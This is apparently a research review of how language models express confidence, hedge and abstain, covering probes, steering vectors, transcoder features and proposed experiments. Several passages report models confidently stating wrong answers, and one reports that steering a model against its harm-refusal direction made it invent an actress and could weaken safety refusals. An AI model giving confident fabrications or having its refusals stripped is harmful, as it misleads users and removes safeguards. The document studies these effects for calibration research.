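Across eight combinations of four models without reasoning and two benchmarks, stated confidence predicted what the model would do with an answer much better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The median gap was +0.13 for category ratings. For numerical ratings it was +0.20, excluding one combination in which Gemma 4 answered "100" over 98% of the time. Log-probability confidence predicted both about equally well, with a median gap of +0.018. The prompt for the second phase falsely warned that some questions had no correct option. Without the warning, GPT-4o abstained on 34.6% of the factual questions instead of 72.2%, but stated confidence still had the larger gap.

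A gap between how well a rating predicts abstention and how well it predicts correctness doesn't prove much alone, because a perfectly calibrated estimate of correctness can produce one. Suppose a model rates half its answers 0.8 and half 0.6, is right exactly that often, and abstains whenever the rating is 0.6. The rating then predicts abstention with an AUROC of 1. But many answers rated 0.6 are right and some rated 0.8 are wrong, so the AUROC for correctness is only 0.62, a gap of 0.38.

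Kumaran uses a residual analysis to get around this problem. He takes log-probability confidence as a proxy for the model's evidence about the truth, fits a linear regression that predicts the rating from it, and keeps the residual. He reasons that if the rating reflects only this evidence and noise, the residual should predict nothing. If the rating also contains a component that inclines the model to commit, the residual should predict abstention and not correctness. For category ratings, the residual predicted abstention in all eight combinations, with a median AUROC of 0.64, while its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, about chance. When he instead predicted log-probability confidence from the rating, the residual still predicted both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63).

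The argument is flawed because the remainder could predict abstention even if the rating were only an attempt to judge correctness. If a model abstains whenever its own noisy estimate is low, the noise affects the decision as much as the rest of the estimate does. The remainder would fail to predict abstention only if the noise were different in each prompt, but a model that misjudges an answer once is likely to misjudge it again when it sees the same answer. Similarly, a quiz contestant who is often mistaken about which answers she knows will still bet according to how sure she feels. Her feeling is about whether she is right, even though it predicts her bets well and her results badly.

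A smaller worry is that some of the agreement between rating and decision may come from the similar format of their prompts. In both, the model sees its previous answer and judges it, whereas log-probability confidence comes from the prompt in which the model gave that answer.

The residual analysis does establish that the part of stated confidence not shared with log-probability confidence is associated with committing to an answer but almost unrelated to correctness. That part could be readiness to commit or a mistaken belief about being right, and these data don't settle which. Kumaran writes that a subjective estimate needn't match the truth to count as confidence. For a user, readiness to commit and mistaken belief have much the same effect.

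The gap also appears in four reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2 Think, where it was positive in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, with a median of +0.16. The residual analysis is less informative for these models. Kumaran could compute log-probability confidence in only seven combinations, and in four of them it was worse than the stated rating at separating right answers from wrong ones. A reasoning model has usually settled on an answer before writing it, so the final token's probability is a poor measure of how uncertain the model was while reasoning. Controlling for such a weak measure can't remove much of the rating's information about correctness.

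### Commitment in the activations

Kumaran also probed the activations of Gemma 4 31B at the token right after the answer, before the model had seen the prompt to decide whether to abstain. A probe at layer 38 predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, while a probe for whether the answer was correct levelled off at about 0.66. At the end of the question, before the options and the answer, the two probes reached only 0.68 and 0.53, so most of the information about the decision arises after that point. Results for Gemma 3 27B were broadly similar.

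The weights of the two probes had a cosine similarity of −0.01. As with Miao and Ungar's probes, that doesn't by itself show that the two quantities vary independently.

The answers also fell into two clusters when projected onto the decision direction. The smaller cluster held 15.7% of them, close to the 15.3% on which the model later abstained. Kumaran calls this a near-categorical signal. But if he fitted the probe on the same 2,000 answers, its thousands of weights could have produced the two clusters by overfitting. The AUROC of 0.94 doesn't have this problem, because it was computed on held-out answers.

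To test whether the signal affects the decision to abstain, Kumaran built one vector from answers with high and low stated confidence and another from answers with high and low log-probability confidence. Their cosine similarity was between 0.35 and 0.48 at the relevant layers of Gemma 4. He removed from each vector the part it shared with the other and added the remainder at the last token of the decision prompt. Steering down along the part specific to stated confidence made the model abstain more. Steering up had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model rarely abstained anyway. The part specific to log-probability confidence also shifted abstention, so the decision depends on both. Kumaran didn't try to separate the two vectors in Gemma 3, where the cached signal was first found and their cosine similarity was about 0.80. The overlap between the two kinds of confidence evidently varies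 between models, even within one family.

### Where this view parts from the readout-failure view

The two sides agree that stated confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. Miao and Ungar think the model has a good estimate of its accuracy but doesn't use it to produce the confidence it states. Evidence from Kumaran's group suggests that stated confidence does reflect the model's evaluation of its answer, but that this evaluation is only loosely related to whether the answer is correct. Much of the apparent conflict may arise because the studies measure different things at different points in the text.

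| Study | Activations read at | Answer already written? | Proxy for internal uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | Last token of the question | No | Semantic entropy of ten answers |
| Miao and Ungar | Last token of the prompt | No | Share of 50 attempts that are correct |
| *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* | Newline after the answer | Yes | Log-probabilities of the answer's tokens |
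| Kumaran and colleagues | Last token before the answer | No, but the options are visible | Log-probability of the chosen option |
| Kumaran | Token right after the answer | Yes | Log-probability of the chosen option |

The column on whether the answer exists is the most important. Miao and Ungar ask for a rating before the model has solved anything, so there is no answer to evaluate and no cached evaluation to retrieve. A model's stated confidence could be unrelated to its chances of success before it answers and still depend on an evaluation of its answer afterward, so both findings could be true of the same model.

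The studies differ on whether the activations contain a good estimate of accuracy that the rating could use. Miao and Ungar's probe correlated with accuracy at 0.80 on mathematics problems. In Gemma 4, on factual multiple-choice questions, the probe for correctness did no better than a combination of log-probability confidence and the two kinds of stated confidence. In Gemma 3, the activations just before the answer predicted correctness slightly worse than log-probability confidence did (0.59 against 0.62). If the Gemma models have more information about their accuracy than they express, linear probes did not find it at these tokens.

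The type of question may explain this. The text of a mathematics problem partly indicates how difficult it is, but it is much harder to tell from a question whether a model can recall who won a particular award. The readout-failure view would then be right for tasks that vary visibly in difficulty and wrong for obscure facts. That is a problem, because confident hallucinations do much of their harm on obscure facts.

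None of this is directly about hedging. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* used GPT-4o-mini to check the answers for words such as "maybe" and "probably" and found none. Its direction comes from ratings of short, unhedged answers after they were written, whereas the VUF comes from questions before any answer exists. The two directions need not be the same, and a cached evaluation of an answer can't explain how the model worded it.

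### What this means for steering, and how to decide

If stated confidence mainly signals readiness to commit, Miao and Ungar's method gives the user a better confidence rating without changing what the model does, because it steers the rating in a separate pass. The model could report 35% confidence in an answer and still give that answer whenever it has the choice to abstain. This may not matter in a chat, where the user decides what to do with the rating. It matters more when the model acts on its own answers, because someone who reads the rating would expect the model to be more cautious than it is.

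Steering the state behind both the rating and the decision would keep the two consistent, but it would also make the model abstain more when its confidence goes down. When Gemma 3 was steered, about half of the answers that appeared or disappeared between the strongest pushes towards low and high confidence were correct. That is not much below the 59.2% accuracy of the answers it gave even under the strongest push towards low confidence. A uniform push therefore removes right answers almost as readily as wrong ones. A developer would need a separate estimate of accuracy to decide which answers to push, and the correctness probes in Gemma suggest that such an estimate isn't always available. Kumaran proposes training the model instead, with objectives that tie the state after the answer to correctness, as well as the words the model uses to report that state.

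An experiment on a single model could separate the views. Gemma 4 31B is a good candidate because its two kinds of confidence are distinct enough to steer separately. A researcher would measure its accuracy by having it attempt each of a mix of mathematics problems and factual questions 50 times. They would also collect its ratings before and after it answers, and its decisions to commit or abstain. They would then fit accuracy probes at the last token of the prompt and at the token after the answer, and push the activations along the accuracy direction after removing any overlap with the decision direction.

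If stated confidence is the model's estimate of being right, both the decision and the rating after the answer should follow this push. On the readout-failure view, the rating should not move, even though the probe predicts accuracy much better than the rating does. On the commitment account, this push should also leave the rating unchanged, but the rating should move with the decision when the researcher pushes along the decision direction instead. If the rating doesn't move, the researcher would need one more check, because a probe's direction can predict accuracy without being the one the model uses. The researcher could test for that by swapping the whole activation after the answer between answers of high and low measured accuracy that the model had rated alike.

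## Whether one direction controls hedging, abstention and confidence scores

Researchers have used steering to change how much a model hedges, whether it answers at all, and what confidence score it gives. Ji and colleagues claim that a single direction governs hedging, and their judge treats abstention as the extreme case of hedging. If that direction also governed confidence scores, a developer could correct all three behaviours together. Otherwise, a model steered to hedge more might still give its answers confidence scores of 95, or start declining questions it could have answered.

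Steering alone can't show whether one direction controls hedging, abstention and confidence scores. Adding a direction to a model's activations can show that it is sufficient to change the wording. Suppressing the direction, by setting its contribution to zero or a neutral value, tests whether the wording depends on it. Neither result is enough to show that the model normally uses the direction.

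Suppose a model hedges whenever u + 0.1v is greater than 1, where u and v are its positions along two directions. On ordinary questions, u lies between 0 and 2 and v between 0 and 1, and both tend to be high when the question is obscure. A probe would find that v predicts hedging, and adding 10 to v would make the model hedge on almost every question. But without steering, v contributes at most 0.1, so whether the model hedges depends almost entirely on u.

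Setting v to 0 would expose this, because hardly any answers would change. But suppression can also mislead. If a model carries the same signal in two places, removing one copy may change nothing even though the model uses both. And v may never be 0 on real text, in which case setting it to 0 can make the model behave oddly for reasons unrelated to hedging.

### Twenty features in Qwen3-4B

*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) compared all three behaviours in one model, Qwen3-4B, with reasoning mode off. The model read 450 short stories, for example about a pencil hidden in a red, white or blue box. In 150 stories the clues leave only one possible box, so the model should say that the pencil is in that box. In the other 300 the clues leave more than one. Depending on the prompt, the model should then say that the pencil might be in a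 particular box, answer "I don't know", or give a score below 5 on a scale from 1 to 5. Each story contains all the information needed, so a correct hedge depends on logic rather than on what the model remembers.

The model consistently expressed certainty when the clues determined the answer. When they didn't, it still expressed certainty in 14% of cases where it could show uncertainty by hedging, 27% where it could abstain and 80% where it gave a confidence score.

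To find the cause, the researchers used transcoders, networks trained to reproduce the output of a model's layers with many features, only a few of which are active at once. They ranked the features in layers 20 to 29 by how differently each one fires in the two kinds of story, and by how strongly it pushes the next word towards "might" or "could" and away from "is" or "did". They took the 20 features that ranked highest on both measures as the uncertainty features.

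They then multiplied the activations of these features on the stories where the model had been wrongly certain. The table gives the results for a factor of 3.

| Form of expression | Wrongly certain answers | Corrected by the boost |
|---|---|---|
| "Might" or "could" | 34 | 32 |
| "I don't know" | 82 | 30 |
| Score from 1 to 5 | 241 | 1 |

The boost nearly eliminates the errors in hedging words (the appendix counts 33 such errors, not 34). It also corrects over a third of the abstention errors, although the researchers chose the features without any abstention data. So hedging and abstention share some internal mechanisms in this model, but the features control abstention much less well than the choice between "is" and "might".

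The score result is harder to interpret. On the wrongly certain stories, the model gave the score 5 an average probability of 0.95, so a moderate push may have been too weak to have a visible effect. Miao and Ungar moved average ratings by tens of points, but they used a vector built from ratings and a much larger push. The wording of the prompt may also be a problem. The model has to rate its confidence "about the answer to the yes/no question", and a model that is sure the clues don't settle the matter could reasonably answer 5. So it is unclear whether scores depend on a separate mechanism.

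Suppressing the features gave a clearer result. On the 206 stories where the model had hedged correctly, the researchers scaled the 20 features down to 75%, 50%, 25% and 0% of their activation. Correct hedging fell from 99% to 69%, 39%, 16% and 0%. Scaling down 20 random features had no effect, and neither did removing the 20 features most specific to certainty from the stories with a definite answer. Mazzaccara and colleagues conclude that certainty is the model's default, carried by many features active in both kinds of story, and that a small group of uncertainty features overrides it. On this account, the model is overconfident when the override is too weak.

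The intermediate steps are the best evidence here that the model uses these features. When the model wrongly said "is", fewer than half of the features specific to uncertainty were active, and those averaged 68% of their usual strength. A cut to 75% or 50% is therefore roughly as large as the drop that accompanies the model's real errors. However, the 68% average covers 2,302 features, not just the selected 20.

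The researchers chose the features because they pushed the model towards "might", then tested suppression on the same correct answers, so some loss was almost guaranteed, though not a loss of 99 points. Also, if certainty is a default spread over many shared features, it would survive the removal of any 20 of them. The lack of effect on certainty therefore shows only that those 20 aren't needed, not that certainty has no mechanism of its own.

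### Does a set of features make one dimension?

Mazzaccara and colleagues write that their results confirm "the linear dimension of uncertainty expression" that Ji and colleagues had found. They argue this from the features' effects in other languages and on another task. Boosting the same features on translated stories raised accuracy on the uncertain ones from 44% to 57% in Italian and from 64% to 71% in Chinese. They also tried the features on questions about how plausible an event is, such as whether someone could chop a carrot using a sword. The model called this certainly possible without the intervention and "an unusual and impractical scenario" with it.

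This is decent evidence that the features represent something more general than the English word "might", although boosting them corrected only about a fifth to a quarter of the errors in each of the other two languages.

Features can be general and still numerous, so generality is not evidence of a single dimension. Each transcoder feature writes its own vector into the residual stream. Suppose one feature writes (1, 0) and another writes (0, 1), and that they are active at 2 and 1 on one question and at 1 and 2 on another. Tripling both activations adds (4, 2) to the first question's vector and (2, 4) to the second's. Both additions raise uncertainty, but they point in different directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.8. The additions would always share one direction only if the features wrote parallel vectors or were always active in the same proportions.

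The results also don't contradict Ji and colleagues, who claim one direction per layer. Twenty features across ten layers average two per layer, and those two might be nearly parallel. The dedicated group of 20 is also less compact than it appears, because the 15 strongest features supply only half of the direct push towards words of uncertainty.

A researcher could test the claim with little extra work by computing a VUF for Qwen3-4B, comparing it with the vectors that the uncertainty features write at the same layer, and then removing the VUF from the activations. If boosting the features still produced hedges, hedging would need more than one dimension. The comparison should also cover factual questions, because Ji and colleagues extracted the VUF from those. The model may represent uncertainty about a forgotten fact differently from recognizing that the clues leave two boxes open.

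### Several parts of assertiveness and stated confidence

Tsujimura and Tagade (2025), in *LLM Assertiveness can be Mechanistically Decomposed into Emotional and Logical Components*, argue against a single dimension of assertiveness. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B to predict how assertive human raters had found 645 texts, including newspaper comments, Reddit debates and statements about science. They then took the activations for the texts the model represented as most assertive and plotted them on a two-dimensional map. The activations formed two groups, which they labelled emotional and logical with help from ChatGPT summaries. Removing the emotional group's vector worsened predictions broadly, while removing the logical group's vector mostly affected predictions for logical texts.

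The finding is suggestive, but the evidence is weak. Only 25 of the texts counted as highly assertive, so each group contains perhaps a dozen. The map comes from t-SNE, which keeps similar items close together but distorts distances and angles, so it can't support Tsujimura and Tagade's claim that the two components are orthogonal. Most importantly, the model was rating texts it hadn't written. A model can be sensitive to emotional emphasis when reading without using it when writing, and a short factual answer such as "Bournemouth" has little room for either emotion or argument. The split may matter more for long persuasive texts, where sounding sure involves more than leaving out words like "maybe".

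*Wired for Overconfidence* offers stronger evidence, but about stated confidence. The researchers asked two 3B models factual questions and then had them rate their answers from 0 to 99. They replaced each wrong answer in the prompt with the correct one and measured how much the model's preference for high scores over low ones changed. For the cases where that preference fell sharply, they traced the circuit, meaning the set of model parts and connections, that carried the difference.

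In Qwen2.5-3B, a circuit with 3,000 of the model's roughly 528,000 connections reproduced over 70% of the difference between the two prompts. Keeping more connections raised the share until it levelled off above 85%. Removing those connections eliminated 75% to 79% of the preference for high scores, and results for Llama-3.2-3B were similar. Most of the effect came from a few components in the middle and late layers, and these were largely the same across different sets of questions.

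When the researchers inserted a plausible wrong answer, the preference for high scores fell by 7.7, compared with 8.5 when they inserted the correct one, and the same ten components were most important. The circuit therefore doesn't detect that the inserted answer is true. It seems to favour the answer the model gave itself, which fits Kumaran's finding that ratings depend more on the model's commitment to an answer than on whether it is correct. The researchers also traced the opposite cases, in which inserting the correct answer made the model more confident, and found that none of the ten most important components were the same.

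So at least two sets of components can change the confidence score. They could still share one direction, because several components can write along the same line in the space they all write to. The study computed a separate steering vector for each component but doesn't report how well the vectors align. It also didn't measure hedging words, so it doesn't show whether the circuit that inflates scores also makes answers hedge less.

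### Declining for different reasons

A model can decline a question because the question is ambiguous, because it doesn't know the answer, or because answering could cause harm. Ji and colleagues leave the effect of different causes of uncertainty, such as underspecified questions and ethical dilemmas, to future work. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, addressed part of this by computing a difference-in-means direction for each of the three reasons for declining, mainly in Qwen3-4B.

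The two questions in each pair differ in one element. "Who wrote the novel Pride and Prejudice?" is paired with the same question about "Starlight Reverie", a novel that doesn't exist. An ambiguous question about a film is paired with a version that gives the year. For each reason to abstain, the researchers used 64 pairs to find the direction and 128 others to test it. Adding the direction at one of the middle layers made the model abstain more, subtracting it made the model abstain less, and random vectors had no clear effect.

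Directions from these matched pairs worked better throughout than directions from two independently collected sets of questions. Ji and colleagues didn't match the two sets of questions they used for the VUF, so a version built from matched pairs might steer better.

The three directions overlap only slightly. At the layers where each worked best, the cosine similarity was 0.19 between missing knowledge and harm, 0.16 between ambiguity and missing knowledge, and 0.09 between ambiguity and harm. Two random vectors with this many dimensions would usually have a cosine similarity within about 0.02 of 0, so the overlap is more than chance. But moving the activation 16 units along the harm direction moves it only about 3 units along the direction for missing knowledge.

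Even so, steering abstention for one reason also affected abstention for the others. In one example, the model was asked who plays Susie Trenton in the film *When We First Met*, and it couldn't recall such a character. After Itai and colleagues subtracted the harm direction, it named Emily Lacey, an actress it had made up. Steering to stop a model from refusing harmless requests could therefore make it hallucinate more, and the researchers warn that reducing excessive abstention could weaken safety refusals.

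Steering along the harm direction changed abstention on ambiguous questions, but steering along the ambiguity direction did not change refusals of harmful requests. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so overlap between the two vectors can't fully explain this difference, which must come from how later layers respond. Without steering, the model refused every harmful request in the test, so a small steering change had to overcome a wide margin before any refusal disappeared.

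Other studies find more overlap. According to Itai and colleagues, Yuri Son and coauthors compared refusals for lack of knowledge with refusals for safety and found a dominant common component, with the differences mainly in late layers. This is closer to the result in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, where 11 distinct directions gave much the same trade-off. The amount of overlap seems to depend on the model, the layer and how the researchers built the pairs. The VUF most likely lies close to the direction for missing knowledge, since the questions Ji and colleagues used were neither harmful nor deliberately ambiguous. A researcher could test this by computing both directions in Llama-3.1-8B and comparing them.

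### Testing whether a model uses a feature

In all these studies the main evidence comes from changing activations, often by amounts that don't occur naturally. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) test the effect of changing a feature only to values it takes on real questions. They begin with a Gemma 2 2B feature, found earlier by Javier Ferrando and colleagues, that fires when a question names an entity the model doesn't know.

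Steering with this feature increased the instruction-tuned model's abstentions on 400 questions about unknown entities from 132 to 316, or by 46 percentage points. Che and Li got these counts by using a language model as judge, which treats a response as an answer if it contains one, however much it hedges. The earlier study counted any response containing certain phrases as an abstention. By that rule, the same responses give 130 and 369 abstentions, an increase of 60 percentage points. The judge's labels agreed well with those of two human annotators, so the smaller increase is probably closer to the truth.

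The published steering pushed the feature to a value of about 118. On a further 400 questions about unknown entities, the feature never exceeded 32 without steering. When Che and Li set it to 15.5, a high but natural value, the number of abstentions rose from 148 to 154, which could be chance. With the feature at 118, there were 196 abstentions. At its natural values, therefore, the feature barely affects abstention, much like v in the made-up model above.

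To measure use, they pair a question on which the model tends to abstain with a similar one that it tends to answer. Installation gives the feature in the answered question the value it has in the other one. Removal does the reverse. Each result is a share of the natural difference in abstention:

installation = (abstention after installing − abstention on known entities) / natural difference

removal = (abstention on unknown entities − abstention after removing) / natural difference

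A value of 1 means that the feature accounts for the whole difference. Che and Li add a test called downstream rescue. They make an edit at an earlier layer that reduces abstention, restore only the feature to its natural value at a later layer, and measure how much of the lost abstention returns. They treat the installation result as evidence that the feature's natural values are sufficient, and the larger of the removal and rescue effects as evidence that the model uses the feature.

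They also applied these tests in Gemma and Llama-3.1-8B to a direction computed in the same way as the VUF, as the difference in mean activations between known and unknown entities. Llama abstained on 120 of 400 questions about known entities and on 299 of the matched questions about unknown ones. Installing the direction's natural value raised abstentions from 120 to 280, which is 0.89 of the 179-question gap. Removing it lowered abstentions only from 299 to 287, or 0.07 of the gap. In the rescue test, the earlier edit lowered abstentions from 299 to 249, and restoring the direction recovered 13 of the 50 lost, or 0.26.

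| What they tested | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 | not run |
| Known–unknown direction, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Known–unknown direction, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| 147 grammar features, Pythia-70M | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

The bottom row is a check that the tests can succeed. In the small model Pythia-70M, a set of 147 features that track whether a subject is singular or plural accounts for nearly all of the model's choice between "is" and "are". The published feature falls far short of this, although the estimates are very uncertain with only 148 pairs, and its installation share could be as high as 0.34.

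The Llama direction is nearly sufficient by itself, yet removing it changes almost nothing. One explanation is that other tokens or layers also carry the information that an entity is unknown, so the model still abstains when one copy is deleted. In Gemma the pattern is reversed, so the result for one model doesn't carry over to another. Che and Li point out that a low removal score can't prove that a model doesn't use a direction, because later parts of the network can compensate.

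Testing a direction at a single place can also greatly underestimate its effect. The researchers tested a direction for refusing when instructed to, in the style of Arditi and colleagues. Removing it at one layer and one token lowered refusals by 6 percentage points, but removing it at every layer and token lowered them by 45.

### The test applied to the VUF

The table sets out how the evidence for the VUF measures up.

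| Claim | What would show it | Evidence for the VUF |
|---|---|---|
| It tracks hedging | The direction separates new questions by how much the model hedges | Shown for the extremes, on three datasets |
| It controls hedging | Pushing along it changes the wording more than random vectors do | Shown, clearly on two datasets and weakly on TriviaQA |
| Its natural values are sufficient | Installing the value from a hedged question produces a hedge | Not among the main experiments |
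| The model uses it | Removing the natural value, or restoring it after an earlier edit, changes hedging | Not among the main experiments |

Steering with a negative α subtracts the same amount along the VUF from every activation, however far along the VUF it already lies. An answer that was already flat may end up further towards certainty than any real question would put it. Ji and colleagues describe this steering as removing the VUF, but removal in the sense used here would set each activation's position along the VUF to that of a matched flat answer, which would be a large change for some questions and none for others.

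It is also unclear whether MUC stays within the VUF's natural range. Checking this would require comparing the total shift over all the steered layers with the distance between the hedged and flat questions, which Ji and colleagues don't report. That distance varies a lot between models. Itai and colleagues found that their unscaled difference vectors were about ten times as long in Qwen3-4B as in Llama-3.2-3B. This supports Ji and colleagues' explanation that Qwen responds weakly because its activations are larger, though Itai and colleagues tested a newer Qwen model.

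Che and Li's Llama result is the closest thing to a test of the VUF, because they used the same 8B model and also computed a difference in means, at the first of the layers that Ji and colleagues steer. But their direction is not the VUF. They computed it at the last token of the entity's name by contrasting known and unknown entities, and they measured only abstention. If the VUF behaves similarly, adding it would produce hedges, but removing it at a single layer would leave most of them in place. Ji and colleagues would then be right that the VUF can control hedging but wrong that it alone governs hedging.

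MUC may only need the VUF to control hedging, because steering along a direction can make a model say "maybe" even if the model never uses that direction itself. Whether the model uses the VUF matters more if a developer wants to predict upcoming hedging from the VUF's value, or to predict what strong steering will do. Steering beyond the natural range may affect parts of the network that ordinary uncertainty doesn't, which could be one reason the model in the Manhattan example disowned a correct answer.

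The missing experiment is an exchange of natural values. A researcher would start with pairs of questions that share a template, such as the birthplace of a famous and of an obscure painter, where Llama-3.1-8B hedges on one and answers the other flatly. At each of layers 15 to 31 they would record how far the last token of each question lies along the VUF. They would then set one question's position to its partner's:

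h ← h + (q − r · h) r

Here r is the VUF, r · h is the current position along it, and q is the partner's position. If the flat question is at 3 and the hedged one is at 8, the formula adds 5 times the VUF to the first and subtracts the same amount from the second. To test rescue, a researcher would alter the painter's name at an early layer so that the obscure painter looks familiar, check that the hedges disappear, and then restore only the original value along the VUF.

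Researchers should repeat the exchange at all tokens, since the refusal result shows how much an exchange at a single token can miss. The tokens the model writes don't match up one-to-one with those in the other answer, so they would need an average value from hedged or unhedged answers. The scoring should separate abstentions from hedged answers, because the average verbal uncertainty that Ji and colleagues use rises with both.

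The same exchange could test whether one direction controls hedging, abstention and confidence scores. In a separate pass, the researcher would ask the model for a confidence score after each answer, with the VUF still set to the partner's value. If one direction controls all three, installing the partner's value should transfer a similar share of the natural difference in each. The 20 features in Qwen3-4B suggest a large share for hedging, a smaller one for abstention and perhaps none for scores. If hedging and abstention moved together, it would be worth subtracting from the VUF whatever it shares with the direction for missing knowledge and installing the remainder. If hedges still appeared on answered questions, the VUF would contain something specific to wording, and not just a weaker form of "I don't know".

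## How far the fix carries over to other models, longer answers and agents

Ji and colleagues tested MUC on short factual questions, using four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. In that setting, the verbal uncertainty direction transfers between question sets. Miao and Ungar found that a confidence direction from a base model still works after instruction tuning. But no one appears to have published a test of MUC on a reasoning model, on answers that make several claims, or on an agent that uses tools. Only the companies that run closed models could test it on those models, because outsiders can't edit the activations.

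### Reasoning models

Reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, seem to have directions that control hesitation. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) built such directions for three reasoning models without using example questions or correctness labels. They sorted words that express doubt or certainty into four kinds: ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. They then found the direction at a given layer that makes the model more likely to write each word. They took the difference between the directions for doubtful and certain words to get one direction for each kind. Pushing the activations along these directions could make the models hesitate and lose confidence even on simple questions.

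The steering part of MUC would probably work on reasoning models. But a model that hedges on simple questions is expressing doubt in the wrong places, and deciding how much doubt to add is harder than steering.

Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) found in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* that that decision depends heavily on the proxy. They scored how decisive each reasoning step sounds in models with up to 671 billion parameters, and compared the scores with three proxies for the model's confidence in the step. DeepConf uses the probabilities of the most likely candidates for each token. RCC combines token probabilities with activations and carries uncertainty from earlier steps forward. Sampling consistency restarts the model at the beginning of a step ten times and counts how many continuations agree with the original, which makes it the closest of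 the three to semantic entropy.

Across whole chains of thought, decisiveness had a rank correlation of 0.63 with DeepConf and 0.10 with sampling consistency. How faithfully the text appears to express internal uncertainty therefore depends heavily on the proxy used to measure that uncertainty. The table shows what this would mean for MUC on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. All values except accuracy are 1 minus the published average, to measure uncertainty.

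| Model | Accuracy | Verbal uncertainty | RCC | DeepConf | Sampling consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B (distilled) | 6.3% | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| QwQ-32B | 11.2% | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.30 |

MUC adds doubt only where internal uncertainty exceeds verbal uncertainty. On these averages it would add nothing in five of the six cases and 0.03 in the sixth, although the models get about nine in ten questions wrong. On some individual questions, internal uncertainty will be much higher than verbal uncertainty. But the models seem to make most of their errors here without being unsure, and MUC can't correct errors of that kind.

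The subtraction also assumes that the two quantities share a scale. Gani and colleagues divide DeepConf's raw score by 8 and clip the result to between 0 and 1. A different divisor would change every gap, and therefore every α.

Reasoning models can also hedge too much. Gani and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a version fine-tuned on long reasoning traces. On graduate-level science questions, the decisiveness of the text fell from 0.80 to 0.46, while confidence measured by the RCC proxy rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.89. Fine-tuning had added self-questioning to the text without lowering the model's confidence. MUC couldn't correct this because its α never goes below zero. Prompts that ask for faithful hedging, which help ordinary models, left the average faithfulness of the reasoning models almost unchanged.

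These scores describe the chain of thought, which a user may never read. A model can express doubt for pages and then give a final answer with no hedging. To help users, MUC should compare internal uncertainty with the wording of the final answer and steer only that answer. Braun and colleagues have a score that could measure the internal uncertainty. They measure how strongly the activations at the end of the reasoning align with their uncertainty directions, and multiply this by the average entropy of the model's next-token predictions over the whole chain. This needs one pass instead of ten, and they report that it beats established methods at predicting errors on four benchmarks. But the score only ranks answers, so a developer would first have to convert it to the 0-to-1 scale of verbal uncertainty.

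### Answers that make several claims

Semantic entropy stops being informative when answers get long. Suppose each answer makes ten independent claims, and any two sampled answers agree on a given claim 90% of the time. Two answers then agree on everything only 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power), or 12% with twenty claims. The sampled answers fall into many small groups and the entropy approaches its maximum, even though the model is fairly consistent about each claim.

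Using a single steering strength, α, for a whole answer causes a second problem. For example, an answer might make two claims, both worded flatly with a verbal uncertainty of 0.1, when the model's internal uncertainty is 0.1 for the first and 0.9 for the second. MUC's formula would give an α of 0 for the first claim and 0.8 for the second. With one α set from the average, both get 0.4, so the answer expresses too much doubt about the first claim and too little about the second.

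So each claim needs its own uncertainty estimate and its own α. Hedges usually come before or inside the claim they soften ("It was probably built in..."), so α has to be set before the model has finished writing the claim. The obvious solution is for the model to write a draft, a second program to split it into claims and score each one, and the model to write the answer again while α changes at each claim boundary. But the second version may not contain the same claims in the same order. The uncertainty expressed in one claim may also carry over to the next, because the model's later tokens depend on the earlier, steered ones.

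The scoring also takes a lot of computation. To estimate confidence in each step of a reasoning trace, Gani and colleagues sampled ten continuations of up to 200 tokens per step, for up to 20 steps. One answer can therefore require 40,000 extra tokens and 200 judgements of whether a continuation agrees with the original step.

Researchers working on individual claims or sentences have so far mostly scored them without changing their wording. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) uses GPT-4o-mini to break a response into self-contained claims of at most 15 words. A verifier, which can be another language model or a web search, scores each claim, and a correction fitted afterwards turns the scores into calibrated probabilities. A claim with a score of 0.85 should be wrong about 15% of the time, and the user can accept it, look for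 evidence or pass it to an expert. A single score of 0.85 for the whole response could hide one very doubtful sentence among several safe ones.

*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) removes the claims whose confidence falls below a threshold, has the model write an answer from the rest, and prints each claim's confidence beside it. *LoVeC* (2025) trains a model to add a confidence score to every sentence rather than every atomic claim, on the grounds that sentences are easier for people to interpret and scoring them needs no extra step to split the text.

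None of these methods steers activations, and I think a developer would be right to prefer them for long factual answers for now. They estimate how uncertain each claim is, which MUC would also have to do, and putting a number next to one claim can't change how the claims around it are worded. Steering would be worth using for these answers only if readers respond better to "probably" than to "70%".

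### What a hedge means to the model and to its readers

Readers could cope with a model that uses hedges in its own way, as long as it is consistent. If "perhaps" always accompanied a confidence of 0.8, people could learn that. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this weaker requirement on 13 models and 11 datasets. For each hedge they computed the model's average confidence in the sentences that contain it:

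MIC(hedge) = average of conf(s) over all sentences s that contain the hedge

Here conf(s) is the share of resampled responses that do not contradict the sentence s. They treated sentences without a hedge as a separate category, then used the averages from one set of questions to predict the model's confidence in new sentences from the same dataset or a different one. The table gives the average error of these predictions for five of the models. It also gives the rank correlation between the hedges' order on one dataset and their order on another, with and without the unhedged sentences.

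| Model | Error, same dataset | Error, different dataset | Rank correlation | Without unhedged sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
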